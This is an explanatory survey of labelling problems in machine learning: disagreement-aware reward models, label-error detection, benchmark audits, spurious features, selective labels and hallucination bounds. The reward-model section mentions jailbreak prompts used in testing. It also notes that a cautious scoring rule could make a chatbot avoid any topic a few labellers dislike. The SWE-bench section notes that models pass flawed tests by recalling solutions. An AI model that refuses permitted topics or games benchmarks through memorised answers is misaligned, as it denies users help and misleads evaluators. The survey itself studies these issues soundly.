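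Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings contain more information about how strong preferences are, provided that people have real preferences and use the scale in similar ways. The average is not always the right goal, however, because a small group with extreme preferences could dominate it. Pooling does less harm when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. The reward model then generally ranks responses in the same order as their average benefit.

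### Reward models that keep disagreement

To make disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A large s means that people may judge the response very differently. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement that would remain with unlimited data, rather than uncertainty from having too few examples.

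Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers had compared chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, labellers chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward models received no information about which criterion the labellers had used. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched labellers' judgements of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

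| Training data and type of score | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, categorical, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, cautious use | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In cautious use, Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the first percentile of its range, which is close to its worst plausible score. A harmful response that some labellers would find very helpful and others would reject has a wide range, so it scores badly. The table also shows that modelling the range did not help by itself, because in ordinary use the categorical model preferred harmful responses more often than the single-score model did. The benefit came from the cautious rule, which gives great weight to the harshest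 judgments and could also make a chatbot avoid any topic to which a few labellers object. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Developers can also use the range of scores to detect a problem in the data. For the categorical models, differences between the responses accounted for 63% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data and 53% with only the harmlessness data. That share fell to 41% when the two datasets were mixed.

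Another approach gives each group its own scores. In *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026), the reward model computes r_A and r_B for each group of labels and divides the gap between them by a number it learns for that group. With a smaller divisor, the same gap gives a more decisive prediction of the group's choices. Groups can come from labellers' backgrounds, from a list of values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or from clustering the explanations people give for their labels. Across several subjective tasks, Parappan and Henao report more reliable probabilities for each group than existing methods produced. But when groups come from clustered explanations, the method uses the labeller's explanation to choose the group at test time, and a chatbot answering a new user has no explanation to use.

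### Does keeping every rating make a chatbot safer?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the handling of disagreement affects a finished language model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. They rated each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The ratings covered 1,761 different pairs of prompt and response, with an average of 3.1 raters per pair.

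Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This counts any difference on the five-point scale, including "agree" against "strongly agree", so it overstates how often people held opposing views. Some differences were between groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If women had a 50% chance of rating a response above a certain point on the scale, men would have a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among white ones. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

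Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and had GPT-4o mini score the toxicity of the resulting models' answers from 0 to 1. These are the average changes compared with the models before fine-tuning:

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
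| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement provides useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety.

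Some of the advantage of keeping all ratings could come from having more training examples, since it leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three times as many as the 1,761 labels left by majority vote. Ali and colleagues report no test with equal numbers. But averaging also leaves one label per item, and it closed 0.071 of the 0.084 gap between majority vote and all ratings, so the number of labels probably explains only a small part of the gap. The result for unanimous items is harder to interpret, because that method discards roughly 85% of the items.

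The success of averaging also weakens the case that the improvement came from preserving disagreement. An average is a single label too, and it doesn't show whether three people all chose "neutral" or chose "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", but it does use every rating. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority. If the ratings are "strongly disagree", "neutral" and "agree", majority vote picks one of them at random, whereas the average rounds to "neutral". This may be why majority vote did little better than keeping one person's rating. The experiment is good evidence against using majority vote on a five-point scale with three raters, but weaker evidence about the yes-or-no labels of a comment filter.

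The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the choice of method. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. GPT-4o mini applied one definition of toxicity to every answer, so the experiment measured progress towards that single standard, not whether people with different views found the models better.

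### One shared standard or several?

The news site has to either hide a comment or show it, and commenters can reasonably expect the same treatment for the same words, which favours a single standard. If the site has a written policy, a split vote may mean the guidelines need more detail, since detailed guidelines removed much of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Keeping every vote means keeping careless ones too, and collecting several votes per comment costs more than collecting one.

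*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that datasets should reflect the diversity of human values as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when this doesn't improve a model's accuracy. It cites Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. Yet the major public preference datasets either have a single labeller per example or publish only the combined label, so other researchers can't check what aggregation removed. The paper calls on developers to publish each labeller's answers and to recruit panels that resemble the population the model will serve.

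Asking people to choose a single best response can also create the appearance of a conflict. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, and could accept more than one. For instance, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can have two good answers: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority. Training on only the top response would discard the other acceptable ones.

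That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. Even if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority winners. The written justifications in Chua and colleagues' study are better evidence, because some gave coherent local or practical reasons for accepting a response that the single-winner rule would drop.

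The two positions are easier to reconcile for a filter than they appear, because the site can keep the votes in its training data and still apply one rule to the filter's output. Xu, Santosh and Plank point to courts, which issue one binding judgment and publish the dissenting opinions with it. The site could train the filter on soft labels and hide every comment that scores above 0.5. It could later change that threshold without collecting the votes again.

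Soft labels do not protect a minority, however. Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognise, and they make up 5% of the labellers. Majority vote gives a training target of 0 and the soft label gives 0.05, so the site shows the comment either way. If the site also records who cast each vote, its editors can see that members of the targeted group agree the comment is insulting, and can give their votes more weight. The editors would have to decide how much more, and for which comments.

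## When is a label wrong, and what do wrong labels do?

People can defend labeling "Nice work, genius" as either abusive or acceptable, but labeling a death threat as acceptable is an error if the site's guidelines count threats as abuse. The harm from such errors depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a share p of a large group of similar comments is truly abusive, and that every label has the same probability e of flipping to the opposite one. The share labelled "abusive", which the filter learns to predict, is then

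p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If e is below 0.5, this share exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does. So with enough data, a site that hides every comment scoring above 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. But at e = 0.1, every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so a site that hides only comments scoring above 0.9 would hide nothing. Random errors also pull scores closer to 0.5, so the developers need more examples to tell whether a group's score is above or below it. At e = 0.2, they need nearly three times as many as with perfect labels.

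Suppose that labellers never mark an acceptable comment as abusive, but miss 30% of the abusive ones. For a group of comments in which a share p is abusive, the filter learns 0.7 × p, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5 only when p is above 0.71. It therefore lets through every group that is between 50% and 71% abusive, and more data labelled in the same way would not help. Developers who knew the error rate could correct this by lowering the threshold to 0.35. No single threshold works when the error rate depends on the type of comment. If labellers miss 60% of coded insults and 5% of open ones, a coded insult that is certainly abusive scores 0.4, while an equally certain open insult scores 0.95.

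### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

A correctly recorded label can also cause a model to make errors if it measures something other than what the developers care about. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues described a widely used algorithm that was meant to select the patients with the greatest health needs for extra care, but used health-care costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts.

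If two people are equally ill, but one can easily see a doctor and costs $10,000 a year while the other can't and costs $6,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person lower. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that costs were equally predictable for Black and white patients, so the usual checks would not reveal the problem. According to figures cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

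Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and cautioned that their findings might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the quantity a medical model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The study of racial biases in health-care data tested a way to compare possible labels before training. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and its results suggest that a small sample is enough to identify the least biased label.

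The news site would face the same problem if it used the number of reader complaints as its label. The counts could be exact, but the filter would learn to hide unpopular opinions along with abuse.

### Finding errors with confident learning

Reviewing 100,000 labels by hand is slow, so developers often use a model to pick out suspicious ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combines several earlier ideas into a method for doing this with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

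The developers first split the comments into parts and train the filter several times, leaving out a different part each time. Every comment then gets a probability from a filter that has not seen its label. Here are ten comments as an example:

| Recorded label | Predicted probabilities of abuse | Average probability of the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.70, 0.55, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.45 |
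| Acceptable | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.30, 0.48 | 0.82 |

The averages in the last column become the thresholds. A comment counts as probably abusive if its probability of abuse is at least 0.45, and as probably acceptable if its probability of being acceptable is at least 0.82. If a comment passes both thresholds, the more probable label wins. Counting the comments gives this table:

| | Probably abusive | Probably acceptable |
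|---|---|---|
| Labelled abusive | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled acceptable | 1 | 4 |

The two comments whose probable label differs from the recorded one are suspected errors. One is labeled "abusive" but has a probability of abuse of only 0.05. The other is labeled "acceptable" but has a probability of abuse of 0.48. This second comment is suspect even though its probability of abuse is slightly below one half, because the separate thresholds account for how rarely the filter gives abuse a high probability. The comment at 0.30 passes neither threshold, so it is not counted.

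The method estimates the overall error rate by scaling each row so that it adds up to the number of comments with that label. The second row becomes 1.2 and 4.8, which gives an estimate of 2.2 errors in ten comments. The developers can ask a person to check the suspected errors, or remove them and retrain, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

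Confident learning assumes that each example has one true label, so it can flag a defensible minority view as an error. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This allows for a leopard being mislabelled as a jaguar more often than as a bathtub, but not for labellers who miss coded insults more often than other insults. If they mark nearly all coded insults as acceptable, a filter trained on their labels learns to do the same. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, so confident learning does not flag them.

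### When the model has learned the mistakes

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured how often this happens in a widely used benchmark for sorting scanned documents. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 pages released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, divided into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers reviewed every page over about two years, and the project lead rechecked every label they rejected or doubted.

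Larson and Leach found about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. About 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the relabelled letters became memos. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions. A different boundary between letters and memos would change the error count.

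Larson and Leach used the review's human check of all 40,000 test pages to test confident learning with eleven models trained on the original labels. Counting doubtful labels as wrong, the review had found errors on 11.8% of these pages, but confident learning's estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. It flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 40% to 57% of the pages it flagged had one. The fewest wrong labels were caught with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven by the original labels. On the 1,166 test pages for which the review supplied a new category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time.

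A model can reproduce a wrong label even when little on the page supports it. About 92% of the pages carry an identification code from the litigation, and pages with similar numbers tend to share a category. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the image models' accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on pages with a usable label, and by 12 to 18 points on pages that the review had found doubtful, uncategorisable or mixed. Some pages contain only the text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of those are wrongly labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set.

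Most of the damage from wrong labels doesn't show up on the test set, because the test set contains the same mistakes. On 1,002 pages from other sources, LayoutLMv3 was 83.7% accurate after training on the original labels and 97.2% after training on the corrected ones. The improvement came mainly from learning to recognise handwritten pages.

### Hard examples and wrong labels

Wrong labels are especially common in tests designed to be difficult. When models approach a perfect score on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples where the models' answers still differ from the labels. Some of those examples are hard, but others have wrong labels and the models answered them correctly.

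*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images deserved several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels but set aside the images on which the relabellers were unsure, which left an error rate of 11.1%. An earlier relabelling puts the rate at 15.7%, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

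Guo then kept only the images that all 66 classifiers in the main test got wrong. This strict screen let through 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. The relation between these shares is

θ = π × c / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that pass the screen, π is their share in the whole set, c is the share of all wrongly labelled images that pass, and f is the share of all images that pass. Solving for c gives

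c = θ × f / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

So about 21% of the wrongly labelled images pass. The same calculation gives about 1.7% for the correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889). An image is about twelve times as likely to pass if its label is wrong.

The screen works much like an error detector, but it misses 79% of the errors. A looser screen would catch more of them and raise more false alarms. For example, a screen could flag every image that a single classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong, which is about a quarter of the images. By the formula, this would catch about 63% of all the wrong labels, but only 28% of the flagged images would have a wrong label.

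Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were suitable for a hard benchmark, meaning that they were correctly labelled, they showed objects from a single class, and no classifier named anything that was in them. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built in a similar way, none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet. Selecting images that classifiers get wrong does not always produce a high rate of label errors. ImageNet-A, another hard benchmark, has an error rate of about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's, according to one person's labels for a sample. After selecting images that classifiers got wrong, its builders had asked people to choose clear pictures of single objects.

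OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit with the same kind of selection. The benchmark contains 500 real software bugs for models to fix, and automated tests decide whether each fix works, so a test result serves as a label. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

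The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had chosen to check problems that models failed. But even if those 362 are all sound, the flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Models could also pass a flawed test by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, an independent research group, now marks it as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

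### Errors in language-model benchmarks

If strong and weak models alike fail a question, it may just be difficult. It is more suspicious if strong models fail where weak ones succeed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a detector on this pattern. Item response theory comes from educational testing, and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of answers. In Land and Bikel's version, the probability that a model gives the official answer is

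floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is the function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the reward model. For a sound question, the curve rises towards a ceiling near 1 as ability increases. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls as ability increases. If that curve fits the answers better, the official answer is probably wrong.

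They applied this to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer. Of all 874 questions for which the falling curve fitted better, 81% had a wrong official answer or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. GPT-5.4 made these judgments based on the opinions of several strong models, so if those models shared a mistaken belief, a correct official answer could be counted as wrong.

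Many of the bad labels came from construction rules, which are stand-in labels, as health-care costs are. For example, a rule may mark a reply as better because it passes a format check, even though the other reply answers the question better. Other errors carried over from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer. In one preference benchmark, the official best reply to a question about Japanese business etiquette says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

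Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for errors in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic preference dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to test their reward models. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found 15 pairs with similar prompts. They then showed a language model one of these neighbours, with its label, and measured how much this changed the probability of the original pair's recorded choice. They flagged the 5.3% of pairs with the most unusual changes and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each one with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the flagged pair's label to be at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs.

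Errors are harder to define in this dataset than in labelled photographs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but only 38 of them were also confirmed by both Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. The three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs they compared. In some of the supposed errors in the training data, a labeller chose a harmful answer over a safe refusal. Labellers for the helpfulness part of the dataset had to choose the more helpful response, so some of them may have followed their instructions.

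These labels also had less influence on the trained model than the mistakes in RVL-CDIP did. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the full dataset and then checked its preferences on the training pairs. They matched the recorded labels on 71% of the clean pairs, but on only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had judged faulty. The other examples had mostly outweighed the suspect ones, as the calculation for random errors would predict. In a single full run, training on a repaired dataset improved test accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

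### Do corrections change which model is best?

Wrong test labels can change how models rank if some models reproduce the errors more often than others. If 10% of the labels are wrong and no model reproduces them, every model scores 0.9 times its accuracy on the correctly labelled examples, and the ranking stays the same. But a model that has learned the errors gets credit for them. Suppose model A is 95% accurate on the correctly labelled examples and never reproduces a wrong label, while model B is 90% accurate on those examples but reproduces 80% of the wrong labels. Model A scores 85.5% and model B scores 89%, so model B ranks higher.

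Published corrections to test labels have often changed model rankings little. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning and human checks on ten popular test sets, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the models' relative rankings. Errors are far more common on ImageNet-Hard, but Guo found a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the old and new rankings, so about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. When Guo accepted only classes that the relabelling had found in the ImageNet images, tau was 0.93 and the top ten models moved by at most two places.

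Correcting labels can change a model's accuracy more than its ranking, depending on whether the original labels still count. When Guo accepted the relabelled classes as well as the original labels, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet part rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the relabelled classes and excluded images that contained none of them, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. In both cases the model gained credit for correct answers that the benchmark had rejected, but in the second it also lost credit for naming objects that were not there.

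Correcting the test labels in RVL-CDIP changed the ranking of the models. Donut and LayoutLMv3, the two most accurate models under the original labels, lost accuracy, while the others that Larson and Leach had trained on those labels gained. A simple linear classifier that combined word counts with image features rose from fifth place to second among the models trained on the original labels, ahead of LayoutLMv3. The top models were only a few tenths of a percentage point apart, so a small difference in how well they had learned the labeling mistakes was enough to reorder them.

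Land and Bikel found a similar warning sign in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that ranks highly on a public leaderboard. It matched the official answer on 78% of the questions they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included benchmark questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

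## What does a model do where its training data are thin or missing?

Even if every label in the news site's data were correct, the filter would still receive comments that resemble few or none of its training examples. Its mistakes on these comments can go unnoticed for a long time because they hardly change its overall accuracy.

### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 95% of the site's comments are in English. The filter misclassifies 2% of the English comments and 30% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 3.4%. A second filter that misclassifies 3.5% of comments in every language has a slightly higher overall rate, but it makes less than an eighth as many mistakes on the comments that aren't in English. Developers who compare only overall rates will choose the first filter, and training on the average loss also favours the first. Measuring the error rate separately for each language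 would show the difference.

Even when each category has many examples, some combinations of categories can have few or none. The data may contain thousands of Turkish comments and thousands of sarcastic insults, but no sarcastic insults in Turkish. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in image collections by counting how often each visual feature occurs within each class. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairings of a species with a feature had no training examples. In Derm7pt, a collection of skin images, a third of the pairings of a diagnosis with a feature had coverage below 5%, meaning that the feature appeared in fewer than 5% of the images with that diagnosis.

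Many of the empty pairings in CUB are probably combinations that don't occur in nature, so the 53.9% figure overstates the problem. But Ahammed and colleagues also found that a model's internal representation of a feature was weaker in classes where the feature was rare. When they reduced the number of examples of a pairing, its representation got worse, which suggests scarcity was a cause. Resampling the data to balance the classes largely preserved the ranking of pairings from common to rare.

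### Rules that agree on the training data

When a combination is missing altogether, several rules can fit the training data equally well and differ only on the missing cases. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered to keep only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't. A model can therefore get all 4,038 training examples right either by judging a review's tone or by checking whether it mentions ambiance. The two rules give opposite answers on the 4,279 test reviews, which come from the missing combinations. A model trained on this data learns to predict that a review is positive when it mentions ambiance.

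Researchers call a feature like this spurious because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer. Real data contain such features by accident. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) cites a classic example from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays can rely on metal tokens in the images instead of signs of disease. Suppose one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another and its tokens look different. A model can then predict pneumonia well by recognising the token, and it will do well on a test set from the same two hospitals, but it fails when a third hospital starts using it.

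Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models can similarly rely on the grammar of a prompt. They fine-tuned open OLMo 2 models of three sizes to complete facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. Each type of fact always had its own sentence pattern, defined by a sequence of parts of speech. Sentences about countries, for example, read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then changed the words, the grammar or the pattern and measured how often the models still answered correctly.

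| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Familiar pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another subject | 42% | 51% | 40% |

When a sentence followed a familiar pattern, the models kept giving the trained answer even when antonyms had changed its meaning. Larger models handled new grammar better than smaller ones, but were no better with a pattern that belonged to another subject.

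The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Shaib and colleagues worded every pattern as a vague association between two things to avoid giving away the subject, so the pattern was often the best clue to the answer they wanted. For example, a writer is associated with a birthplace, a language and an award, and only the pattern showed which one to name. Their results for models they had not retrained are mixed. In a test of tweet sentiment using prompts with synonyms, switching to a pattern from elsewhere lowered OLMo 2 7B's score from 85% to 48%, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% either way.

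### The Uber crash of 2018

Developers can also leave a case out of the rules they write themselves. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

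The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. The classification changed several times but was never "pedestrian". With each change, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down towards her phone.

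A lack of training examples of people walking beside bicycles at night could plausibly explain the changing classifications, but this is a guess, and none of the causes the NTSB listed concerns training data. The NTSB attributed the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

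Even with the same unstable classifications, the software could have predicted that the woman would cross the car's path if it had kept its record of her movement. Uber made this change after the crash. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and found that this braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of them. More varied training data might have produced the right classification sooner, but the crash is mainly evidence that the design relied too heavily on correct classification.

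### Outcomes that nobody records

Collecting more data usually helps with rare cases, but not when an earlier decision determines whose outcome gets recorded. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from studies of medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation.

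Suppose a bank lends to 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of them (5%) fail to repay. If the bank had lent to everyone, there could have been between 300 and 4,300 defaults, depending on how many of the rejected applicants repaid, so the overall default rate lies between 3% and 43%. With a million applicants and the same lending policy, the range would be the same. The extra records make the 5% figure more precise, but they contain no outcomes for the people the bank rejects. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that the average loss over all applicants cannot be determined from such data without further assumptions. A test set from the same records has the same gap, because it measures the model's error only on people who received loans.

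The usual assumption that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as borrowers who look the same on paper fails if loan officers acted on something they didn't write down, such as evasive answers in an interview. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. One common correction gives extra weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants, but a bank that rejects everyone without a credit history has no such borrowers to weight.

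Differences between decision-makers can make up for some of the missing data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that one decision-maker might have accepted someone whom another rejected. If a bank assigns loan applications to officers at random, the loans that lenient officers approve provide evidence about the people whom strict officers reject. The bank can learn about applicants whom every officer rejects only by lending to some of them.

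*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines an algorithm that selects some job applicants for interview partly to learn more about people like them. The researchers had to evaluate the algorithm using a firm's past records, which contained interview results only for the applicants the firm had chosen to interview, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

The news site could create the same problem itself. If it retrains the filter on moderators' decisions about reported comments, comments that the filter has hidden will never get a label, because readers can't see or report them. The filter's unnecessary removals would then be missing from the data, however long the site kept collecting it.

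### Facts that appear once

Where a language model has few relevant examples, it often produces a plausible false statement, called a hallucination. Gaps are especially hard to fill when the missing fact can't be inferred from others. A model can spell an unfamiliar word by analogy, but it can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, derived a lower limit on how often a model will make up such facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, extended the result to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". The extended result applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. Informally, their rate of false answers is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

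Suppose the training text states people's birthdays 10,000 times. Of these statements, 2,000 are about people whose birthday is stated only once, and the other 8,000 repeat the birthdays of better-known people. The model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because 2,000 / 10,000 is the share of statements that appear once. This share is calculated from all statements, including repeats. If the text instead covered 10,000 different people, with 2,000 mentioned once and the rest at least twice, there would be at least 18,000 statements and the share would be at most about 11%.

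The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appear. If the data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them give a birthday found in no other statement, then a statement picked at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the other 9,999 lack. A new statement from the same source has about the same chance of giving a birthday that is not in the data, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Pretraining pushes the model to produce each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should belong to people whose birthdays are not in the training data. The model has to guess those, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

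To prove the result, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier. They mix equal numbers of true and randomly chosen false statements, and accept a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test. In the example, the model cannot recognise true statements about unseen birthdays. These are 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the mixture, so the model's rate of false output is at least about 20%.

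The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With N = 10,000, the third term is about 0.90. The bound is then below zero and gives no information, so the 20% in the example rests on the informal version. With 10 million statements and the same s, the third term shrinks to 0.04, and the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is about 15%.

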